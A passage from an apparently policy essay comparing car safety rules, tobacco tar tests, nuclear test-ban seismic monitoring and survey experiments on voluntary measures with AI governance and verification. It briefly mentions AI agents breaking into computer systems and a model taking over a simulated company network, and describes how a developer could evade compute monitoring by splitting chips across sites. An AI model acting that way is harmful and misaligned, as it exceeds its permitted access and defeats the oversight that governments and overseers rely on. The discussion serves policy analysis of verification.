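In the early 1960s, American carmakers and safety campaigns mostly blamed crashes on bad driving. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that this placed too little blame on manufacturers. Drivers would always make mistakes, but engineers already knew how to make many crashes survivable. Much of the injury came from a "second collision", when the occupants hit a rigid steering column or a hard dashboard. Nader thought manufacturers neglected these dangers because style and power sold cars.

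Weinberg used Nader's safer car as an example of a technological fix, since it was expected to reduce deaths without requiring people to drive better. Nader, however, wanted the government to force manufacturers to build it. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles, banned the sale of new cars that did not meet them, and required manufacturers to notify owners of defects. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968.

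Since 1970, the regulator has been the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers test their own cars and certify that they comply, and they can sell a new model without NHTSA's approval. But NHTSA can buy the same cars, repeat the tests and order a recall, so a company that cheats risks more than bad publicity.

Even with this power, the regulator needed more than twenty years to get airbags into every new car. Most Americans did not wear their seat belts, so in 1969 officials proposed automatic protection, either an airbag or a belt that fastened itself. They also tried requiring a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement in 1974.

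In 1977 the government adopted a rule requiring automatic crash protection in cars. It cancelled the rule in 1981, arguing that manufacturers would fit automatic belts that owners could detach. Insurance companies challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had not justified the cancellation, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court also wrote that the industry had long waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags.

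In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a compromise. Manufacturers would have to put automatic protection in 10% of cars for the 1987 model year, rising to all cars for 1990. But the government would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989.

Dole's rule made displacement official policy, but in the opposite direction from the AI cases, because it allowed state laws on seat belt use to replace a technical requirement for automatic protection. Carmakers paid for campaigns in favour of these laws, and many states passed them. But a number of the laws fell short of the federal conditions, some deliberately, and the technical requirement survived. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

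The country therefore got both belt laws and airbags, although the rule had offered manufacturers a way to trade one for the other. The trade's public conditions and deadline helped, because a state that wanted both could write a belt law that did not meet the conditions. When a company lets legislators believe that a voluntary measure makes a law unnecessary, nobody has to specify what the measure must achieve to replace the law.

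### Lives saved, and Peltzman's objection

NHTSA (2015) estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The number saved each year rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people used lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the total, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

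The 1966 Act did not save all of these lives. The estimate includes equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and improvements that no standard ever required. Belts also help only the people who wear them. Belt use had reached 86% by 2012, partly because of state laws requiring it. Here the technical measure and the law on behaviour were complements, because each saved more lives with the other in place.

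In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel better protected drive less carefully, which undoes the benefit of safety devices. If a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 20%, drivers cancel out the gain if they have 25% more crashes (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete and that regulation had not reduced road deaths. Some of his data suggested that regulation reduced deaths among people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths.

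NHTSA's total can't be used to refute him, because the agency starts with the crashes that happened and calculates how many more people would have died in them without the equipment. This method would not identify any crashes that happened only because drivers felt safer.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using changes in belt use across American states. They found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive more carelessly. Belts reduced total deaths, though by clearly less than NHTSA's estimates implied. Safety+Health's article *NHTSA* reports that the death rate among occupants of cars and light trucks fell 81% from 1960 to 2012. Several causes contributed to that fall. It is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim of a complete offset, but a partial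 offset remains possible.

Smokers compensated much more fully than drivers. Someone addicted to nicotine wants a certain dose and will notice within minutes if a cigarette provides less, whereas few drivers are seeking a particular risk of death.

### Why officials could correct one test and not the other

The tar test was just as misleading when the FTC ran it honestly on its own smoking machines, which it did for about twenty years before leaving the work to an industry laboratory in 1987. The industry invented the test's settings and hid what it knew about compensation, but industry control does not fully explain the test's failure.

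*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of tobacco to argue that transparency alone is insufficient, because companies can distort what the public understands, and that someone independent must verify their claims. This is right but incomplete, because an independent laboratory that repeated the FTC's test would have confirmed the tar figures. Someone also had to check whether people who smoked cigarettes with lower tar readings were healthier.

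That check was much easier for cars. Carmakers can design for a crash test too, but a fatal crash happens at a known time in a known model, while lung cancer develops over decades, during which a smoker may change brands several times. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) notes that NHTSA has collected data on fatal crashes, including the type of vehicle, since 1975.

The two agencies also had different powers. NHTSA could change a standard and make every manufacturer meet it, even if lawsuits and elections delayed the change. The FTC could act against deceptive advertising, but it had no authority over how companies made cigarettes. Once it knew the test was flawed, the most it could do about the test was withdraw its support.

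Capability evaluations are more like tar readings than crash tests, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to compare the scores with. Lesser accidents, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems, could provide a partial check if developers had to report all of them.

### Tobacco as a warning about AI evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use tobacco to argue a different point, that demands for more evidence can delay AI regulation until long after a country needs it, as happened with smoking, acid rain and climate change. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." They compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 and dismissed the evidence for the risks it addressed. When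 Newsom vetoed the bill, he also called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper and colleagues don't claim that every call for evidence is dishonest. They mainly argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but is a reason to adopt "process" rules at once. Process rules make developers document their work, which produces the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 Britain had only the first item on the list, an AI institute.

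Casper and colleagues expect companies to complain about the burden of process rules, and reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Others may fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy ought to work.

The recommendation is stronger than the comparison with tobacco. By 1965 several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the Surgeon General had said publicly that smoking caused it, so the industry was denying evidence that already existed. Much of the evidence about the most extreme AI risks really is missing, so an AI researcher who uses wording similar to a tobacco company's may be making a fair comment rather than an excuse.

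Low-tar cigarettes also show the mistake of acting on too little evidence, rather than waiting too long for proof. Officials in the 1960s recommended these cigarettes as safer because of a plausible theory and a machine reading. Demanding better evidence would have protected smokers. It also mattered who had to provide that evidence. The industry's critics had to prove harm, while the companies could imply safety without proving anything.

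The tar figures came from something like a process measure, and for four decades they gave the public uniform, regularly updated information about the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues recognize that simple benchmarks can be poor guides to harm, and their proposals for outside assessment and scrutiny in court would help. But the tobacco case suggests that a reporting rule also needs a set date for checking whether the numbers predict harm, and an agency that can replace them if they don't.

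Cars are a better precedent for Casper and colleagues' proposal. Congress regulated in 1966, before anyone could say how many lives each device would save, and the regulator then collected the records needed to estimate this. But about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads every year, which gave the regulator many cases to study. AI developers could document everything the proposal calls for and still leave regulators with very few serious accidents to count.

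## Seismic monitoring and the nuclear test ban

American regulators could buy a car, test it and order its maker to fix it, but nobody has that authority over a nuclear power. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s, each wanted to know whether it could catch the others cheating. Seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth, offered a way to detect secret tests. Research on monitoring eventually produced a network that could detect violations of a ban, but for years opponents used doubts about monitoring to argue for delaying the ban.

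### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear bomb that explodes in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. If it explodes deep enough underground, the debris stays there and only seismic waves get out. The United States first managed this in September 1957 with a test called Rainier, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT, or 1.7 kilotons.

About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from the Rainier nuclear test, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Seismologists therefore have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, where it happened and what caused it.

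In 1958 seismologists had one accepted way to tell whether a seismic signal came from an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first wave should lower the ground at some stations. Background noise often hid this first movement.

Small explosions are harder to identify because their waves fade into this noise. A tester can also weaken the waves by setting off the bomb in loose sediment, where the signal is only one-seventh as large as it would be in tuff, a volcanic rock, although the explosion will probably leave a visible hole. In theory, a tester can weaken the signal far more by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a cavity so large that the surrounding rock springs back instead of breaking.

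### The Geneva conference of experts

The Soviets wanted to agree on a ban before setting up monitoring, because they feared that inspectors would be spies. The Americans wanted monitoring first, because they thought a closed society could test in secret.

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused at first, saying a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower then called technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would settle the details, whereas the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

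The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with data from only one underground nuclear explosion. They considered three networks.

| Proposal | Size | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 posts | Existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests |
| American study | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 posts | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

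The experts recommended a monitoring network based on the British plan. Inspectors would visit the sites of events that the network could not identify. The Soviets estimated that there would be about 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated up to 100. Each visit would require a search of 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The experts did not settle who would order the visits. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, and the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

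### New data and new doubts

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that, based on Hardtack II, a new series of tests in Nevada, the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than 5 or more. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. Even so, only two of the eight Hardtack explosions had produced seismic data good enough for the purpose.

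Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true figure was about zero.

Decoupling caused even more alarm. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a big enough cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought a tester could probably reduce a bomb's apparent size about tenfold, so a 20-kiloton explosion would look like 2 kilotons. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade one. The cavities proved hard to build. In 1962 the Americans planned one for a 100-ton explosion at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

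In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that registered at least 4.75 on the seismic magnitude scale. American experts converted magnitude *m* into yield *Y*, in kilotons, with the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

At 4.75 this gives about 19 kilotons. But the relation depends on the rock, and later research produced quite different answers.

| Relation | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
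|---|---|---|
| American estimate in 1960 | 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981 | 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992 | 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | About 2.5 kilotons |

The limit would have been about four times as strict for the Soviets as for the Americans, though neither side knew it. The Soviets accepted the limit in March but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not agree to a quota of inspections.

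By the end of 1962, President Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev was offering 2 or 3. American research by then suggested that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 15 unidentified events above the old limit each year. If inspectors faced 12 harmless events and one secret test, chose sites at random, and always recognised a test site when they visited it, they would have a 23% chance of finding the test with three inspections and a 62% chance with eight. If the Soviets cheated once a year for five years, the chance of catching them at least once would rise to 73% with three inspections a year and 99% with eight.

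Three inspections would therefore have given poor protection against a single test but fairly good protection against a long programme. Seismologists could calculate such odds, but they had no special authority to say which odds were good enough. Richards and Zavales trace much of the trouble to governments repeatedly asking technical experts to settle what was ultimately a political question.

Some people used the technical doubts to oppose a treaty they would have opposed anyway. The physicist Edward Teller warned that a cheat would have the advantage, just as a bootlegger has over the police. Yet he also opposed the 1963 treaty, even though it mainly banned tests that were easy to detect. Eisenhower and Kennedy apparently wanted a complete ban, and their caution was more reasonable. The sceptics were right on one important point, as the first-motion method turned out to be very unreliable.

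### The treaty that left out underground tests

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to compromise. The following July, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators met on 15 July and agreed on a treaty ten days later. Its five short articles included no monitoring provisions, because each country expected to detect violations with its own equipment.

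The governments banned most of the tests they could already detect and left out the ones they argued about, which is the best evidence that better detection brings agreement. But Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and a complete ban would probably have lacked enough support there even if the two sides had agreed on inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the partial treaty on conditions that included an extensive programme of underground tests and better monitoring.

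Underground testing was something of a technological fix. American engineers had developed it partly because of growing concern about fallout, and it dealt with that problem without requiring anyone to stop designing bombs. Since fallout had created much of the public demand for a test ban, underground testing may have prevented a complete ban. It may also have made the 1963 treaty possible, because the military could give up testing in the air only if it had somewhere else to test. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, about one a week.

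### What the research money bought

Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel that examined decoupling recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government provided funding on that scale. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

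In the early 1960s several seismologists found a better way to identify explosions. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but an explosion's surface waves are much weaker. When researchers compared events in Nevada whose interior waves were equally strong, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times as large as the explosions'.

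Seismologists could identify about 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be nuclear tests, and could use surface waves to identify the rest. By the end of the 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

A comprehensive ban did not come until 1996, long after detection had improved, which suggests that poor detection was not the main obstacle. Weinberg had hoped that technology would allow time for social change, but seismology advanced much more in that time than diplomacy did.

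Good monitoring removed one objection to a test ban, but governments still had to want a ban, and talks did not progress until politics changed. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations in 1993, while the United States and Russia were agreeing to cut their arsenals. The talks gained momentum in 1995, when countries indefinitely extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

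### A working network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Its monitoring system is designed to have 170 seismic stations, about as many as in the 1958 plan, along with instruments that detect radioactive material and sound in the air and oceans. The 50 main seismic stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America. That magnitude corresponds to an explosion of about 150 tons under the later Nevada formula, if the formula holds for explosions that small.

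The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, says it can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere in the world (WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

Yet the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine whose ratification is missing, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents again cited the limits of verification. On-site inspections, which were much disputed in the 1960s, can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

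Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. The network is partly responsible because it makes a secret test riskier, but it can't be the only cause, since the United States stopped testing in 1992, before the network existed. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and no network can disprove an accusation about an explosion too small for it to detect. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten the monitoring.

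### What an AI agreement would have to observe

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but training an AI model produces no such signal. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one serving customers. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on the large numbers of specialised chips that training requires.

The Illinois audit law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a developer uses 40% of that capacity, training such a model in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. That many chips are hard to hide in one building because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. A developer might instead spread them over ten smaller sites, much as a country might hide a nuclear test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to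 muffle the seismic signal.

The limit would also shift as methods improved. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, developers would need only about 3,200 chips after two years. A limit on computing, like the limit of magnitude 4.75, applies to something easier to observe than the danger itself, and the relation between the two can change.

| What a government needs to know | Possible methods | Main gap |
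|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | Sales and customs records, physical counts | Smuggled chips and unrecorded older stocks |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity records | Smaller sites, and no view of what the chips are doing |
| What the chips are doing | Security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them | Much of the technology is unfinished or untested |
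| What the developer is planning | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Staff may not know, or may be afraid to speak |

The first two rows rely mostly on existing tools. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the test-ban term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the other country's sites. But these methods work best for finding chips and buildings. An agreement about how developers train or use their models would also need the third row.

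Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually verify rules for large-scale AI using six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several of these checks at once. But they warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Monitoring devices must also prove compliance without exposing a company's secrets, and the Soviet fear of espionage suggests that governments may find them hard to accept.

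Automated research makes the problem harder. If AI agents do much of the work of designing better models, a country could make progress through many small experiments, without a training run large enough to attract attention.

In July 2026 an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to slow automated AI development. The request resembles the decision to fund seismology before anyone had agreed on a comprehensive test ban. Companies can already pause their own work, as OpenAI did that summer, but their competitors have no good way to check that they have. Verification would address Anthropic's worry that a careless company might carry on while a careful one paused, although somebody would still have to decide to slow down.

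### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States, the two governments most able to make such an agreement, have started to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said in September that they had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

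On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He added that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that for that channel to work, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A warning could still come late, since OpenAI took days to link the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

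Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He described no way to check this. An outside observer can't see whether an officer approved an attack, let alone whether the officer had time to question the computer's advice. Experience with human review in welfare and hiring suggests that having this time matters at least as much as the approval itself.

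The rivalry continued through the talks. Three days before the meeting, the United States Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Better records of where chips are could help both chip controls and an AI agreement. But China has little reason to help build a tracking system that it expects the United States to use against it.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allow. The dialogue had produced no published agreement on verification by the end of the Shenzhen summit. The leaders were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

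### Waiting for perfect verification

Requiring perfect verification first could delay an agreement indefinitely. American officials held out for more inspections, partly because of estimates that later proved far too pessimistic, and underground testing continued for decades. Monitoring improved most after the 1963 treaty, when seismologists had real tests to observe. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise start with large data centres and new chips, which they can count, and extend the rules as verification tools improve.

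A single secret AI training run could matter more than a single secret nuclear test, which would rarely have changed the balance of power between countries that already had large arsenals. The training run might produce a system that gives its owner a decisive advantage or that nobody can control. A government that believes this will reasonably demand better odds of detection than Kennedy did. But it should compare an imperfect agreement with no agreement, under which its rival could do the same training run openly.

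Starting with the easy part may relieve the pressure to do the rest, as the 1963 treaty probably did. A first AI agreement could reduce that risk by funding work on verification and setting a date for the next round of talks. Governments could also decide in advance how likely verification must be to catch a violation. Engineers would then have a target, and opponents would find it harder to demand more each time the tools improved.

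## Experiments on whether a mild remedy weakens support for a stronger one

The 1963 treaty probably relieved some of the pressure for a complete test ban, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in Britain without its AI testing institute either.

Collecting more cases is of limited help because companies often adopt voluntary measures when they expect a law. Voluntary measures would therefore tend to appear shortly before laws. The measures could seem to have caused the laws even if they had delayed or weakened every one.

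Random assignment avoids this. An experimenter decides by chance which people are offered a mild remedy, then asks everyone about a stronger one. If the groups are large, they will be similar in politics, age and everything else, so a big difference in their answers probably comes from the mild remedy. But researchers can only randomise what people read in a survey, not what a parliament does.

### Green electricity and the carbon tax

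Some of the best experiments on displacement concern "nudges", which change people's behaviour by changing how a choice is presented. For example, a government can require electricity companies to put each household on a renewable plan unless the household opts out. This default costs almost nothing, and many people stay with it.

The economist George Loewenstein had long worried that people would treat nudges as a substitute for taxes and regulation. Richard Thaler, who co-wrote the book that made nudges famous, replied in 2017 that the only source anyone cited for this view was an opinion piece by Loewenstein and a colleague. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall that two of them read the exchange and were puzzled that nobody had tested the question. They published six experiments on it in 2019.

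In Study 1A, 201 Americans recruited online read about a green default and a carbon tax of $40 a ton, then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and 55% chose the tax, alone or with the default. Both groups had read the same descriptions, so they differed only in whether they could also choose the easier option, the default.

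The later experiments varied this design. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the default had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if that probability is below 0.05.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it | Probability |
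|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| 1B, same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| 1B, tax described as painful | 399 | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| 2, green default | 402 | 45% | 26% | Below 0.001 |
| 2, pension default | 400 | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
| 3A, default considered first | 409 | 61% | 43% | Below 0.001 |
| 3B, public policy alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| 4, default considered first | 379 | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

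Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons that involved a green default, but three of the falls were not statistically significant. The researchers' combined analysis makes it very unlikely that the whole pattern was due to chance. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 15-point fall came from the smallest experiment, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 29 points. When the researchers repeated the comparison with twice as many people, the fall was about 8 points.

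Study 2 tested whether people dislike adopting two policies at once. Some participants could combine the carbon tax with a default that enrolled employees in a pension. Support for the tax did not fall, so a mild remedy seems to displace a stronger one only when both address the same problem.

In Study 3A, people decided on the two policies one after the other. They were less likely to adopt the carbon tax if they had considered the green default first, but considering the tax first did not make them less likely to adopt the default. The same thing happened with pensions, where support for expanding social security fell from 59% to 41% when people considered a savings default first.

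Experts also showed this effect. For Study 3B, the researchers wrote to 4,455 alumni of a public policy school, and 641 completed the survey. More than half had held a job that influenced policy. Considering the green default first reduced their support for the carbon tax by 17 points. Support for expanding social security fell by 10 points, which was not quite significant, but among those with policy experience support fell significantly on both issues. The alumni also rated the green default as slightly more effective than the carbon tax, which would surprise most economists.

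Study 4 tested whether a warning could counter the loss of support for a carbon tax. The researchers told some participants that green defaults shift only a fraction of customers, that household electricity causes a small part of emissions, and that the default would therefore achieve very little. In this group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the default first without the warning. Support for the default barely changed (79% with the warning, 82% without). Telling people that governments could use the revenue to lower other taxes also raised support for the carbon tax, to 73%.

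The evidence that the warning worked is a little weaker than it sounds, because the fall in support it was meant to prevent was not significant in this experiment. But support did differ significantly between people who read the warning and those who didn't. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will accept a small improvement while knowing that it is small.

A default is a behavioural measure rather than a technical one. Like an AI evaluation, it looks like a cheap, painless way to deal with a problem that might otherwise need an unpopular law. But the participants had a reason to hope that the default would be enough, because a carbon tax would raise their own bills. Few voters would notice the cost of a law on frontier AI developers, so they have less reason to hope that evaluations will be enough. Ministers who are worried about growth, and the developers themselves, have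 much more reason to hope so.

An evaluation can also frighten people, whereas a green default gives nobody a new reason to worry about the climate. Reading that a government institute tested a model may reassure people, but reading that the model took over a simulated company network may make them want a law.

### Voluntary programmes and political pre-emption

The e-cigarette maker JUUL stopped shops from selling its sweet and fruity flavours. Malhotra (2019) regards this as political pre-emption, meant to head off harsher rules such as a ban on all flavours. A company that restrains itself may be able to reduce public demand for a law, whereas lobbyists try to change how legislators respond to that demand.

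*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for stricter laws among voters, environmental activists and government officials. The questions covered six disputes, including overfishing of bluefin tuna, plastic packaging and insecticides that may harm bees. Participants first said whether they supported a strict law, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna. They then imagined that companies had voluntarily agreed to a milder measure, and answered again.

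The researchers varied whether all the companies or only half joined the voluntary programme, and whether the programme was ambitious or modest. With tuna, an ambitious programme closed 40% of the fish's waters to fishing, and a modest one closed 20%. The table shows how many points support for the law fell on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives ranges because each person considered three disputes, and *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports a separate result for each.

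| Group | People | All companies, ambitious | All companies, modest | Half the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation charity | 2,374 | 20–21 | 13–16 | 1–3 |
| Signatories of a climate petition | 1,722 | 17–19 | 10–13 | About 0 |
| Government officials | 923 | 11–12 | 7–10 | About 0 |

The 1,708 members of the public responded in much the same way, except that they hardly distinguished between ambitious and modest programmes. Activists did distinguish between them, but even they gave companies a lot of credit for modest programmes.

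Some of the modest programmes added little to what the law already required. In the dispute about cars, the proposed law required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The modest programme promised 40, but existing law already required an average of 38 or 39 across cars and light trucks. In the dispute about insecticides, the modest programme offered farmers free training in how to protect bees, although the labels already had to carry instructions on this.

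The share of companies that joined mattered more. The researchers varied this share in another experiment, with 608 officials. The proportion of officials who supported the law fell by 2 percentage points when half of the companies joined, by 3 when three-quarters did, by 6 when 95% did, and by 11 when all of them did. Raising participation from 95% to 100% therefore lowered support by 5 points, almost as much as the first 95% had.

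In a 2017 early version of their paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation only when nearly all companies took part. In the published version, they described the effect as strongest when all companies did. For AI, this suggests that an industry-wide pledge like the one in Seoul could weaken support for a law much more than a single company's framework. It also suggests that one prominent company could prevent this effect by refusing to sign.

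These experiments have weaknesses. Only 9% of the officials invited to the larger survey completed it, and about three-quarters of those worked in local government, where they would never vote on a national ban on bluefin tuna. Participants also had to assume that the companies would keep their commitments, which makes a voluntary programme look better than it might in real life.

Asking people the same question more than once could also have prompted them to change their answers. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with two more experiments, each on about 2,000 Americans. Some participants answered only once, either after reading about a voluntary programme or without reading about one. Reading about a programme reduced support by about the same amount as before, which supports the earlier result, although the same team ran the new experiments.

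Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", and that it may therefore be more important for independent bodies to audit companies and tell the public what they find. Study 4 in the carbon tax experiments supports telling the public. An audit that shows how little a programme achieves could work like the warning about the green default, if people hear about it.

### When company action helps a law

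*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and selling eggs from cage-free hens. Public support for a law could rise after companies adopted the practice, so company action doesn't always reduce that support.

This may not contradict the other experiments, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that required the practice companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond it. If several large egg producers have already got rid of their cages, a law that requires the rest to do the same seems affordable and fair. A voluntary measure could therefore make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass a stricter one.

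That explanation fits California, which made companies' safety frameworks compulsory but did not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. One state's history can't confirm it, but it is a more specific prediction than the claim that voluntary measures displace law.

A mild measure might also get people used to acting on a problem, so that they later accept a stronger one. Hagmann and his co-authors suggest that others look for this "foot in the door" effect. Their experiments could not have found it, because participants made all their decisions within a few minutes.

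Dana and Nadler cite a theory that a company may adopt costly standards because it hopes to trigger regulation that will burden its competitors more. They also note that officials with some discretion may demand more from a company that has shown it can do more. A company that adopts standards voluntarily to prevent regulation therefore takes some risk of attracting it.

Research on solar geoengineering has also had mixed results. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, and critics have long feared that it would weaken the will to cut emissions. In a study in Germany, published in 2016, Christine Merk and two colleagues tested this by letting people spend real money on carbon offsets. People who had learned about the particles spent more, apparently because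 the technology alarmed them. Other researchers have found that support for cutting emissions fell somewhat when people read that geoengineering could be a major solution.

The German result may be the closest parallel to AI safety, because a technical measure can be a sign of how bad things have become. People who hear that a company keeps its model in an isolated environment may wonder what the model would do outside it.

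### Why a company might forestall a law, and when that is efficient

Survey experiments show how people react to a voluntary measure designed by someone else. Economists have tried to work out which measures companies would choose to offer.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published one of the best-known models in 2000. In the model, people who want a law passed have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, and they do this only if they expect the law to give them enough in return. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by offering just enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

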